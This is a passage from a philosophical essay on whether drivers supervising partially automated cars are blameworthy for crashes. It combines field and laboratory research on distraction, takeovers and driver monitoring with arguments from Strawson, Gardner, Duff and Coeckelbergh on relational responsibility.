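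In the best-described trial, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 volunteers around Boston a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver is meant to keep a hand on the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers drove as they would in their own cars. Analysts then watched video of their motorway driving and noted when they ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or used the controls.

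Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups of drivers separately. All three were distracted more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. In two groups, distraction increased between the first fortnight and the second. The other group was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time with the system on, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In 2021, Reagan's team had reported on ten drivers whose attention slipped only in the second fortnight. The larger study suggests that attention can slip much sooner.

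These were small groups of well-educated volunteers in 2017 cars. The most distracted group had also received different training, which put more emphasis on the system's benefits, so it is unclear what caused the difference. People also choose when to switch the automation on. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* describes drivers who used Level 2 systems for more than 70% of their driving over six to eight weeks, but less when the driving was demanding. They might have done some of their multitasking on those easy stretches even without the system. But the same drivers multitasked more and triggered more warnings as they got used to the system, which easy roads alone would not explain.

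Video shows hands and eyes, so it is good evidence about the driver who looks at a screen but poor evidence about the second driver, whose eyes stay on the road while her mind wanders. Evidence about her has to come more from the laboratory research that Bainbridge drew on. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that monitoring gives people too little to do, so they become less vigilant and react more slowly.

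### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, gave the standard account of situation awareness, which an inattentive operator lacks. She divided it into three levels: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what they will do next. On the motorway, a driver has to notice the car ahead, understand that it is standing still, and foresee that her own car will hit it unless she brakes. The last step is harder for a driver supervising an automated system than for one driving manually, because she must also judge whether the system has detected the obstacle and will act on it.

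Trent Victor and colleagues showed in 2018 that drivers supervising an automated car can badly mispredict what it will do. On a test track, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour before it came to an obstacle that it would not avoid, either a stationary car or a bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

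On a test track, some drivers may have assumed that the experimenters would not let them hit anything dangerous. Most drivers did avoid the crash. But the experiment is evidence that a driver can watch the road and still not know what she needs to know, because she can see the stalled car clearly and hold a false belief about what her own car will do.

### Failures that give no warning

An automated system can alert the driver when it reaches a limit it can recognise. The invented crash involved what engineers call a silent failure. The system never detected the stalled car, so it gave the driver no warning.

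In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) gathered 16,446 recordings of Level 2 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and reviewed 749 safety-critical cases by hand. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30% of the 323, a vehicle plainly visible in the video was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. This suggests that such mismatches are a recurring part of dangerous takeovers, though the recordings do not establish which component was at fault or whether the factory system had internally registered the vehicle.

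During a silent failure, the driver's only warning is the view through the windscreen. Wang and Zhou measure this warning as "looming", the closing speed divided by the distance left. For the invented car, looming rises from 0.19 per second when the stalled car comes into view at 150 metres to 0.71 per second at 39 metres, during the four seconds the driver spends looking at the screen.

They also fitted a model to how people brake after taking over, and used it to estimate how a human driver would have handled the preceding approach. For each 0.01 per second by which looming exceeded the model's prediction, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. We would expect this if drivers notice when the car is not slowing as they would have slowed it. But the measure only modestly improved the prediction of takeovers, and a driver can make the comparison only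 while she is watching.

### False beliefs about the car

A supervisor also needs to know what the system is doing and what it can do, and the controls do not always make this easy. In the Volvos, the steering assistance sometimes became inactive in tunnels, on bends and beside exits without lane markings, until an update made it more continuous. Adaptive cruise control could run without the steering, so a driver who missed the change on the display might believe the car was still steering when it was only controlling its speed. Human-factors researchers call this mode confusion. The accelerator adds to the difficulty because pressing it overrides the automation in some cars and switches it off in others. It is unclear how often such confusion leads to crashes.

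There is better evidence that people overrate what their systems can do. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* reports a survey of drivers with General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on. Super Cruise users were the most likely to think that doing these things was safer with the system on than off, and ProPILOT Assist users were the least likely. The IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller told CBS News that many drivers in the survey had had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been.

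Drivers can trust a system too much even when their confidence comes from good evidence. Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car when a collision is imminent. According to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), cars fitted with it ran into the back of other vehicles 49% less often. PARTS is a partnership of carmakers and the American government, and its analysis covered 7.7 million vehicles in crashes. But the version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with them by only 8.5%. A driver who has read about the first figure might reasonably trust her brakes in a queue of traffic, but she would be quite wrong to trust them to prevent a crash with a pedestrian.

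Product names may mislead too. IIHS said that the name Autopilot "implies Tesla's system is more capable than it really is", CBT News reported. Tesla says that Autopilot does not make a car autonomous and needs a fully attentive driver. The survey only partly supports the criticism. Super Cruise users were at least as confident as Autopilot users, though their system's name has no such implication, while ProPILOT Assist users were more cautious even though their system's name includes "pilot". Advertising that shows hands-free driving, and the experience of driving that way, could easily matter more than a name. Whatever its cause, a false belief about the car can mislead even a driver who is watching the road carefully.

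Bainbridge's other worry, loss of skill, is still mostly a prediction for cars. It is plausible, since people get worse at things they stop practising. Coeckelbergh expects it of people who no longer drive all the time. But field trials that last a month or two are too short to show whether drivers brake or steer worse after years of automation. By her argument, partial automation could also make Bainbridge's predicted loss of skill more dangerous, because the driver would mainly need the skill in emergencies.

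### How long it takes to take over

Most research on takeovers concerns conditional automation (Level 3), where the driver may do something else until the car asks her to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The data behind an earlier meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019) have the same range, so the newer review probably rests largely on the same experiments. The upper end is an outlier, since only one of the 519 takeover times described in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the 2019 data, was longer than 8.7 seconds.

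These figures do not transfer directly to the invented crash. They are averages for groups of people, many of them tested in simulators, and takeover times in real cars can differ substantially. Many of the experiments also used an alert to signal when the driver should respond. A supervisor at Level 2 may have to notice for herself that she needs to respond, and takeover times measured from an alert do not include the time this takes.

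Drivers often step in without being asked. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged. This is weak evidence of vigilance, because the median lead was 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake commonly switches the system off. More importantly, a collection of takeovers includes only the occasions when someone took over, so it cannot be used to measure how often drivers failed to notice that they should.

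The danger continues after the driver touches the brake. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

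### The invented crash in numbers

The invented driver is going 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, when the stalled car appears 150 metres ahead. We assume she takes 1.5 seconds to react and her brakes then slow her car by 7 metres per second every second, which is firm braking on a dry road.

She covers 27.8 × 1.5 = 41.7 metres while reacting. Her braking distance is her speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 27.8² ÷ 14, or about 55 metres. The total is about 97 metres, within a metre of the Queensland Government's figure for a dry road. If she looks away first, the distance she covers while looking away comes off the 150 metres.

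| Time looking away | Distance left when she looks up | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 m | She stops with 53 m to spare |
| 2 seconds | 94 m | She hits the man at about 21 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 67 m | She hits him at about 74 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 39 m | She hits him at 100 km/h, a tenth of a second before the brakes act |

The impact speed rises quickly once the driver looks away for more than two seconds. After two seconds, the car hits the man at 21 km/h, with about 4% of the energy it had at 100 km/h, and he might survive. One more second raises the impact speed to 74 km/h. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) reports a similar threshold in real traffic, where looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash.

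Both assumptions are fairly generous to a driver who has been supervising. If she had been watching the road and took the review's average of 2.72 seconds to respond, she would still stop with 19 metres to spare. After a two-second glance away, the same response time would mean hitting the man at 81 km/h instead of 21. How hard she brakes matters as much. In Wang and Zhou's rapid-closing cases, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and at that rate even a driver who never looked away would hit the man at about 27 km/h. She would probably brake harder than that, since drivers do so when the danger is greater, and many of these cases may not have required more. At 5 m/s², which 17% of the drivers exceeded, she would stop in about 119 metres.

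The same arithmetic applies to someone who sees the obstacle but trusts the car to brake, as some of Victor's drivers did. Suppose her system normally slows at a comfortable 3 m/s². It would have to start braking about 129 metres from the stalled car, and until then she couldn't tell whether it was going to. To stop in time herself, she has to start reacting by 97 metres, which leaves her just over a second to realise that the car is not going to brake.

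### Shared steering and the feeling of control

If the problem is that the driver has nothing to do, one remedy is to give her a task. George and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the steering in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so she can feel its steering and correct it. In *traded control*, the automation steers alone until she pushes hard enough on the wheel, then stops steering completely and resumes after she lets go.

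The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. They could steer but not brake. Each did one manual run and eight automated ones, four with each kind of control. On every automated run the car silently steered into the path of a motorcyclist, and would have hit him if the participant had not intervened. The researchers had warned the participants that the system might detect objects wrongly.

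Participants responded faster with shared control and left a larger safety margin to the motorcyclist. They also tended to rate their control and their understanding of the car more highly, although the rating comparisons were exploratory. Part of the difference in reaction times may come from the measurement method, because the researchers used different signals to detect the driver's response in the two modes.

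The ratings were a poor guide to performance. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. They suggest that a late response requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control than a small early one. Felt responsibility was relatively high in both modes and did not differ significantly between them. Neither how often people intervened nor how far they departed from the automation's path predicted it. In written answers, some participants said they felt less responsible on monotonous stretches or when they were not physically steering, and more responsible when overtaking.

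Because the participants were students and researchers aged 23 to 36, George and colleagues present the findings as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating control, and make no general claim about drivers. They also point out that feeling in control does not prove that one is. The results on vigilance call for particular caution because participants met eight failures in about 14 minutes of automated driving, with a warning beforehand. That would keep almost anyone alert, whereas a driver on a motorway may go for months without a failure.

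Telling people they were responsible was apparently enough to make them feel responsible, even when the system's limits may have made it harder for them to act on that feeling. This may be the most useful finding for judging a driver. The invented driver might sincerely accept that she is responsible for watching the road without knowing what is on it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also favours shared steering. Some cars switch off lane centring as soon as the driver steers, and others let her steer along with it. Drivers used to the first kind are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). People choose their own cars, so the design may not explain the whole difference, but carmakers can change the design.

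### Monitoring drivers, and what drivers learn

Another remedy is to have the car monitor the driver. Older systems sense only whether she is turning the wheel slightly, while newer ones can use a camera. Slides published by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describe how Super Cruise monitors the driver's face and issues escalating alerts to make her look at the road or take the wheel.

Reminders change what drivers do. In an IIHS study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 14 people who were new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Escalations fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth.

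The drivers had largely learned how to satisfy the sensor. First reminders became 26% more frequent over the same period. Around the time of the alerts, drivers also looked away and did other things more, and they more often had both hands off the wheel. About half of the alerts had come when they already had a hand on the wheel, so they were learning to nudge the wheel rather than watch the road. David Harkey, the IIHS president, said that people trained to treat nudging the wheel as paying attention will do exactly that.

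A camera that follows the driver's gaze is harder to fool, but it cannot detect a driver's mistaken expectation, and its alerts may come too late. When IIHS first rated the safeguards of 14 systems, it found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (CollisionWeek, 2024). One of Nissan's systems, among the better performers, gave audible and visual alerts about six seconds after the driver disengaged. Seven others did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. With alerts this slow, the invented driver, who looked at the screen for four seconds, would have hit the man before her car warned her. Such monitoring can shorten long lapses and perhaps discourage habitual inattention, but it does little about a single short glance away at the wrong moment.

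Defenders of partial automation can reply that supervising is a skill, and that drivers may improve at it with practice, as they do at other driving skills. Drivers who use automation less in demanding conditions show some judgement about its limits, and people can learn that their cars handle certain bends badly. Someone who has had to intervene a few times may also be more wary than a novice. But learning depends on feedback, and a supervisor gets very little. If she looks away for four seconds and nothing happens, the experience suggests to her that looking away is safe. She would learn to watch a car that failed every few miles, but if it fails only every few years, she mostly learns to trust it. Better systems may therefore make attentive supervision harder to learn.

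The field trials mostly fit this pattern, since distraction tended to grow or stay high as people gained experience. They don't rule out that better training could work. The Boston volunteers had far more instruction than new-car buyers usually get, but it covered the car's features and didn't include drills in detecting failures.

### Whether the cars crash more

Independent studies of partly automated cars have found neither the increase in crashes that one might expect if supervision weakens attention this much, nor the safety benefit that some carmakers advertise.

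The PARTS analysis compared cars by the equipment they left the factory with. Lane-departure warning together with lane-keeping assistance, which steers briefly when a car drifts, reduced single-vehicle road-departure crashes by 5.3%. The reduction was 4.4% in cars that also had lane centring, which steers continuously. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% without lane centring and 10.6% with it. Lane centring seems to have made little difference.

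Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked at police-reported crashes of Nissans and BMWs on the kind of roads their systems are designed for. BMWs with partial automation did not leave their lanes significantly less often than those with lane-departure prevention alone. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates, but their rates were also lower on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom have had the system on. Something else about these cars or their owners was therefore probably responsible. IIHS suggests headlights as a possible cause, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have good ones and the difference in crash rates was largest in the dark.

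Cicchino reviews other studies with similar findings. General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise showed no meaningful difference in the relevant crashes. Tesla's published figures favoured Autopilot, but the gap in crash rates narrowed once a researcher adjusted for the amount of motorway driving. She concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents real-world crashes.

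In *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that distraction was named as a factor in 28.7% of crashes with low-level automation in use, against 9.8% for other vehicles. They used a language model to extract the data from news reports, and they acknowledge that journalists may find a distracted driver in an automated car a better story. The percentages are also shares of reported crashes, not crash rates. They therefore add little to what the field trials show about distraction.

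Drivers may be paying less attention even though no effect on crashes has been measured. Steady steering and a longer following distance could prevent about as many crashes as inattention causes, and emergency braking may prevent some of the others. The comparisons are also imprecise, because most of them show which cars had a system but not whether it was on at the time. Harkey sounds more hopeful than Cicchino, his colleague at IIHS. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), he worried about distraction but said that partial automation "can also have a positive safety benefit". Their views are compatible, since a system might have benefits under good conditions that do not show up across all its users.

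### What a careful supervisor could have known

This research bears on the epistemic condition more for some drivers than for others. For the driver who looked at her screen, it mainly explains why she was tempted. Automation makes a glance at the screen feel low-risk, and many people look. Nothing in these studies suggests that she was unable to leave the music alone, so she could have known that the man was there. The arithmetic shows that she would then have had time to stop.

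It is much less clear that the second driver could have known about the stalled car. The evidence suggests that ordinary, well-meaning people are likely to lapse when they supervise a reliable machine for long enough, and even watching the road may not protect them from a mistaken expectation. But researchers have measured visible distraction far better than wandering thoughts, so nobody yet knows what share of careful drivers would have missed the car after an hour on that motorway. Applying Timpe's test of culpable ignorance requires a figure of this kind, because the test depends on whether most people in similar circumstances would have known.

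On Rudy-Hiller's revised view, a driver's responsibility for a lapse also depends on whether she knew that her attention might drift and how to prevent it. Psychologists may eventually establish how common such lapses are and how well drivers foresee them. But it is a moral question how common a lapse must be before it is unfair to blame someone for it, and whether a driver who knows she cannot supervise for two hours is obliged to switch the system off.

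## Whom the driver answers to, and why that may be a condition of responsibility

The control and knowledge conditions concern the driver and what she is doing. Coeckelbergh's social-relational condition adds the people she may harm. This is attractive because blame requires someone who blames and often involves a victim, so an account of responsibility that mentions neither seems incomplete. But philosophers who call responsibility relational make at least three different claims.

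Coeckelbergh's *perception claim* is that a person is responsible to others only if she perceives them as people who matter. The *address claim* is that others must be able to put a moral demand to her, and she must be able to understand it and reply. The *standing claim* is that whoever calls her to account must be entitled to do so. It matters which of these is true, because the driver in the invented crash did not perceive the man in time to do anything for him, but she can understand his family's questions and answer them.

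### The foggy road and the driver who never looks

Coeckelbergh supports the perception claim mainly with his example of the disguised person on the foggy road. He seems right that we cannot hold the driver responsible for running her over. But the driver both failed to perceive her and could not have perceived her, and we cannot tell from the example which of these facts excuses the driver.

On a clear road, a driver can fail to see someone she could have seen. Suppose two drivers are each travelling at 100 km/h towards a man 150 metres away, a distance they cover in 5.4 seconds. One looks at her screen for four seconds and glimpses the man in the 1.4 seconds before she hits him. The other looks at hers for five and a half seconds and never sees him. If we could blame only drivers who perceived their victims, the second driver would have a defence that the first lacks, because she looked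 away for longer. Hardly anyone would accept that. A driver who hits someone in fog is excused because he could not have seen the person, assuming that this was not his own fault.

The usual requirement, that the driver could and should have foreseen the harm, already allows for this. Sartorio includes this requirement in a principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes: if someone is responsible for X, X causes Y, and the relevant epistemic conditions hold, then she is also responsible for Y. Here X is looking at the screen and Y is the man's death. The driver could have left the screen alone. Looking at it made her miss the man and so kill him, and she should have known that looking away might kill somebody. The argument does not assume that she ever perceived him.

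The driver had to see the man to exercise responsibility towards him, because she could not brake for someone she had not seen. But when we ascribe responsibility to her, we also consider her choice to look down and what she would have seen if she hadn't. Her failure to see him excuses her only if it was not her own fault.

Even the driver in the fog may be to blame. If he was driving at 100 km/h and the fog hid everything beyond 50 metres, he could not have stopped for anyone, disguised or not. The disguise excuses him only if he was driving slowly enough to stop for a person he could recognise. If he saw a dark heap in the road and drove over it, he took the risk that it was alive.

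### Whether the perception claim adds a condition

Perceiving others as people who matter could mean noticing that a human being is there. The driver on the foggy road fails to do this, but Aristotle's epistemic condition already covers his case. Perceiving others this way could also mean believing that they matter morally. On accounts that require awareness of an act's moral significance, the epistemic condition covers this too. Someone who sincerely believes that other people do not matter morally is much like Rosen's slave-trading lord, and theorists of moral ignorance already disagree about whether he is to blame.

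But a driver may know that the cars around her contain people, believe that people matter, and still treat them as obstacles. She fails to drive with due care because she lacks regard for them, not because she is ignorant of anything. The perception claim therefore adds something to the epistemic condition, as an account of what it takes to *exercise* responsibility.

As an account of *ascribing* responsibility, it reaches the opposite of the right conclusion about this driver. P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the starting point for much recent work on responsibility, argues that we hold people responsible through *reactive attitudes* such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the good or ill will that others show us. We resent someone who injures us out of contempt far more than someone who injures us just as badly by accident. Resentment carries a demand for due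 regard, and an accident excuses someone because they did not flout that demand. A driver who treats other people as obstacles does flout it, so on Strawson's account her failure to see them as people is a reason to blame her.

An impatient commuter who thinks of cyclists as vermin might have an excuse if she could never have learned to see them differently. The philosopher Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raises him to be just as cruel. JoJo grows up to torture his subjects and is happy to be the sort of person who does. Wolf thinks it may be unfair to blame him, because his upbringing left him unable to appreciate that he is doing wrong. Others, including Talbert, reject this excuse and think JoJo's contempt is enough for blame. But even Wolf excuses JoJo because of his incapacity, not simply because he sees his subjects as worthless, so the commuter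 can't claim the same excuse for her view of cyclists.

The driver in the invented crash felt no contempt for anyone, so it is less obvious that resentment suits her. Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when things are as it represents them. Fear is fitting when the thing feared is dangerous. On Strabbing's (2019) account, resentment contains the thoughts that the person showed too little good will and that she could have shown more. Suppose the man's sister resents the driver who looked at the screen. Her resentment is fitting if the driver put a song ahead of the safety of anyone who might be on the road, since she could easily have done otherwise. If the sister resents the other driver, whose mind wandered, it is hard to say where that driver showed too little good will or whether she could have done better, so the sister's anger might not be fitting, even though it would be easy to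 understand.

### Being someone who can reply

Strawson also distinguished two attitudes we can take to a person who does harm. In the participant attitude, we deal with her as someone in a relationship with us, whom we can resent, thank or forgive. In the objective attitude, we regard her as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We take the objective attitude to small children, for example. In the philosopher Gary Watson's terms, we *exempt* them from blame altogether, whereas we *excuse* an ordinary adult who turns out to have meant no harm.

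Strawson distinguishes two attitudes towards the wrongdoer, so his distinction doesn't support a condition on how the driver sees her victim. It does help to explain why a bored driver whose mind wanders is still a person whom others can hold responsible. Strawson exempts people who are seriously impaired in their capacity for ordinary relationships, and a bored driver is not. Research on supervision might encourage the mistaken view that she is no more responsible than a faulty sensor, because psychologists who explain lapses by monotony, and recommend cameras and alarms to prevent them, are taking an objective view of drivers. Their research may still help to excuse her, if it shows that her lapse involved no disregard for anyone.

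Watson explained in 1987 why this capacity for relationships should matter. He thinks reactive attitudes are at root a form of communication, and that it makes sense to address a demand only to someone who can understand it. Blaming a person with very little moral understanding therefore loses its point. Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), extended the idea to moral obligation itself. He argues that some reasons exist only because one person can make a claim on another. A death would be terrible, and that gave the driver a reason to watch the road whether or not anyone demanded it. On Darwall's view she had a further reason, because the people ahead were entitled to demand that she not endanger them.

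Michael McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) gives the most developed version of the address claim. He describes holding someone responsible as an exchange in stages:

1. *Moral contribution*: someone does something that carries moral meaning, as when the driver looks down at her screen.
2. *Moral address*: someone responds with blame, as when the man's sister asks how she could have done that for a song.
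3. *Moral account*: the driver replies, perhaps with an apology, an excuse or a defence.

McKenna argues that a sufficiently impaired person cannot begin such an exchange, because nothing she does expresses the kind of will that blame is a response to. The driver who looked at her screen can take part at every stage. The driver whose mind wandered is just as able to reply, but it is doubtful whether she made a moral contribution in the first place, because an involuntary lapse may express no attitude to anyone.

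David Shoemaker divides responsibility into three kinds. *Attributability* concerns what an action reveals about a person's character, *answerability* concerns the judgements behind it, and *accountability* concerns how much regard for others it shows. The first driver's glance at a screen reveals little about her character unless she glances habitually. But she can say why she thought the song was worth it, and others can object that she showed too little regard for them. The second driver made no judgement that she could defend or withdraw. If she is responsible for her lapse, she is probably responsible in the sense of accountability, and only if proper regard for others includes staying alert for their sake.

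Critics of the address claim think it excuses some of the worst people. If blame requires someone who can understand it, then a person with no moral sense cannot properly be blamed, however cruel he is. Talbert and others reply that blame can be a form of protest, which may be legitimate even if the wrongdoer never understands it. Watson himself later allowed that a seriously impaired person might merit some blame for a wrong without being accountable for it. This dispute matters much more for machines than for ordinary drivers, who understand well enough what other people expect of them.

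### What Gardner and Duff disagree about

Coeckelbergh draws on two legal philosophers for his relational view. He cites Antony Duff for the idea that responsibility is answerability, and John Gardner's *The Mark of Responsibility* for the claim that responsibility is always to someone. Duff does hold a view of this kind, but Gardner's article argues against it.

Gardner starts with *basic responsibility*, the ability to account for oneself by offering justifications and excuses. A justification gives adequate reasons for what one did, while an excuse admits that those reasons were inadequate but points to a belief or emotion that one did have adequate reasons for. He thinks rational beings want to be responsible in this sense, even when they would like to avoid the consequences. His example is a series of English cases from the early 1990s about women who had killed their abusers. Some of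 them could have pleaded diminished responsibility on psychiatric evidence, which was easier to argue and, like provocation, would have reduced murder to manslaughter. Their campaigners insisted on provocation, which meant showing that the women's anger had been reasonable. In Gardner's view, pleading diminished responsibility would have demeaned the women by treating them as people who could not explain themselves.

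The driver has a similar choice. She can argue that she had good reason to believe the car would brake, which is an excuse and invites questions about how good her reasons were. Or she can blame the machine's dulling effect, which explains her behaviour without giving a reason for it. A driver whose mind wandered can offer only the second kind of explanation, because people don't let their minds drift for a reason. Lapses are therefore awkward for Gardner, because if being responsible means being able to explain one's conduct by one's reasons, it is not clear how anyone can be responsible for something she did for no reason. Figueroa Rubio, who has examined Gardner's concepts in detail, also finds that some types of responsibility are hard to understand in terms of basic responsibility.

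Gardner accepts that explaining oneself takes a listener, but denies that it has to be a particular one. Someone could give the same account to a judge, to her friends in the pub and to strangers on a bus. Whether it is a good account depends on her reasons, not on whether her listeners find it convincing. He adds that courts hear such explanations in public, which he regards as the law's clearest rejection of the relational view.

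Duff defines being responsible as being answerable to a person or body with the right to call one to account. In a later, more conciliatory reply to Duff, *Relations of Responsibility* (2011), Gardner agrees that the word also has this sense, but he still denies that basic responsibility is relational. Basic responsibility is an ability, he argues, and people can owe one another the exercise of an ability but not the ability itself. The driver is able to explain herself whether or not anyone has a right to an explanation, but she is responsible in Duff's sense only if someone has that right.

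Coeckelbergh therefore misreads Gardner, and this matters because Duff's view isn't enough for Coeckelbergh's purposes. Duff requires that someone be entitled to an answer from the driver, but not that she had that person in mind, or even perceived them, when she acted. A burglar has to answer to a court even if he never thought about it during the burglary. The claim about perception therefore needs a separate defence.

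Gardner's account also raises a doubt about the address claim. He argues that a responsible person must be able to respond to reasons when she acts and to give those reasons afterwards. Suppose the crash injures the driver's brain, so that she can no longer follow what people say to her. Gardner would count this against her responsibility for the death. Most people would probably say that she is still to blame for it but can no longer answer for it. The ability to reply is a plausible condition for calling someone to account now, but a less plausible condition for her having been at fault at the time.

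### What relation the driver had to the man

Duff and Gardner also disagree about why one person has to answer to another. Duff looks for an existing relationship between them. He thinks people normally answer to a country's criminal courts as its citizens or guests. Gardner thinks such relationships are seldom needed. He says that as a cyclist he ought to stop at a red light in Oxford for the same reason as in Thailand or Chile, because riding through it is dangerous.

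In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Duff gives three reasons for obeying safety rules such as speed limits, and they apply equally well to the rule that a driver must supervise her car constantly. People misjudge risks, so they should follow a simple rule instead of deciding each time. They owe one another some assurance that they are acting safely, and strangers can get it only by seeing others follow public rules. And a driver who exempts herself claims to be superior to her fellow citizens, who, she implies, must obey because they can't be trusted.

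Gardner points out that the first two reasons hold between complete strangers. He doubts that the third has much to do with citizenship, because drivers who think they are above the rules are comparing themselves with other drivers. He cites a 1986 study in which 80% of drivers rated themselves above average. He thinks it would be immoral to take more care around fellow citizens, or fellow drivers, than around anyone else on the road.

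Gardner seems right about roads. If either the man or the driver had been a tourist, she would have owed him the same care, because her being able to kill him was enough to create that duty. Coeckelbergh accepts something close to this when he says shared humanity is enough to ground a duty not to harm. But then the relation between them did not depend on her noticing it. The man had a claim to her care before he came into view, and she wronged him even if she never saw him. If an unseen victim had no such claim, the people drivers overlook most completely would have the least grounds for complaint.

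### Who may blame her

The claim about standing concerns the people who do the blaming. Duff (2018), in *Responsibility and Reciprocity*, describes a responsible person as answering *for* something, *to* someone with the standing to ask, under the norms of a particular practice. Someone who fails to meet a friend for a drink owes the friend an explanation, but can tell a stranger who demands one that it is none of her business. A death on a public road is a public matter. Other road users depend on drivers to keep watch, so they have good grounds for wanting an answer, and a court can demand one on behalf of the public.

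Hypocrisy is a more likely objection to the driver's critics. A man who has often changed the music at 100 km/h himself, without ever hitting anyone, might condemn her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace argues that such a hypocrite denies the equal standing of persons, because he shields himself from the blame he directs at others. Fritz and Miller add that our right to blame one another rests on that equality, so he forfeits the right. Todd replies that this would also disqualify someone who is merely inconsistent and blames one acquaintance but not another for the same thing. He suggests that hypocrites lack standing because they are not really committed to the values they appeal to. Bell doubts that hypocrites lack standing, since their blame can still teach someone or persuade her to change.

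On Fritz and Miller's view, the man can recover his standing to blame her by blaming himself as well. This requirement seems sensible, given how many drivers do other things at the wheel once the automation is on. He can say she did wrong as long as he admits that he has done the same and was lucky.

A critic's lack of standing does not make the driver any less blameworthy. She can object that this critic has no right to blame her, but someone else may still have that right. Duff makes a similar suggestion about entrapment, where agents of the state have induced a person to commit a crime. He thinks entrapment is best understood as a bar to trial rather than a defence to the charge, because the state has lost its right to call the offender to account. By analogy, a carmaker whose advertisements show people driving with their hands off the wheel might be badly placed to reproach the driver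 for trusting the car, even if the reproach is true.

Duff argues that those who do have standing must treat the driver with respect, take her answer seriously, and be ready to answer to her in turn. They also need some idea of what a satisfactory answer would be. If nothing she could say about the car or the road would change their minds, they are not really asking her anything. *The Reciprocity of Criminal Responsibility* (Duff, 2024) separates answerability from liability partly for this reason. A defendant has to answer for a wrong once the prosecution has proved it, but is liable to punishment only if she has no answer that clears her. The same distinction suits a driver whose mind wandered. It is reasonable to ask her to answer for the man's death, and she may have a good answer.

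### Answering after the crash

Coeckelbergh describes driving responsibly as responding to others during the drive and also afterwards, if they ask for an account. So even if the driver could not exercise responsibility towards the man in the moments before the collision, she can still exercise some of it later.

Gardner uses the duty to stop and report a road accident as an example. If the law requires everyone involved in a crash, and every witness, to report it, the driver has to report it herself even if a hundred others already have. But the justification for this duty may be impersonal, namely that someone should report each crash, no matter who, and that requiring everyone to do so is the surest way to make this happen.

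The driver's duty to explain herself is different, because nobody else can perform it for her. A witness can report that a car hit a man, but only the driver can say why she was looking at a screen, or that she was thinking about work and doesn't remember the last kilometre. If she was at fault, she also owes an apology, mainly to the man who died. His family can accept an apology for their own loss, but they can't forgive her on his behalf.

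### A driverless car with nobody inside

Now suppose the car that kills the man is an empty driverless taxi (Level 4) on its way to collect a passenger. Its sensors may have detected him, and its software may have classified him as a pedestrian. But if Coeckelbergh is right that recognising someone as a person requires consciousness, the car did not perceive him as someone who mattered, so it does not meet the condition set by the perception claim.

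But the driver who looks down for five and a half seconds fails it too, and we still blame her. She could have seen the man and cared about his safety, and other people were entitled to expect both of her. An engineer might say the taxi should have detected him, but would mean only that it didn't work as it was supposed to, like a smoke alarm that fails to go off.

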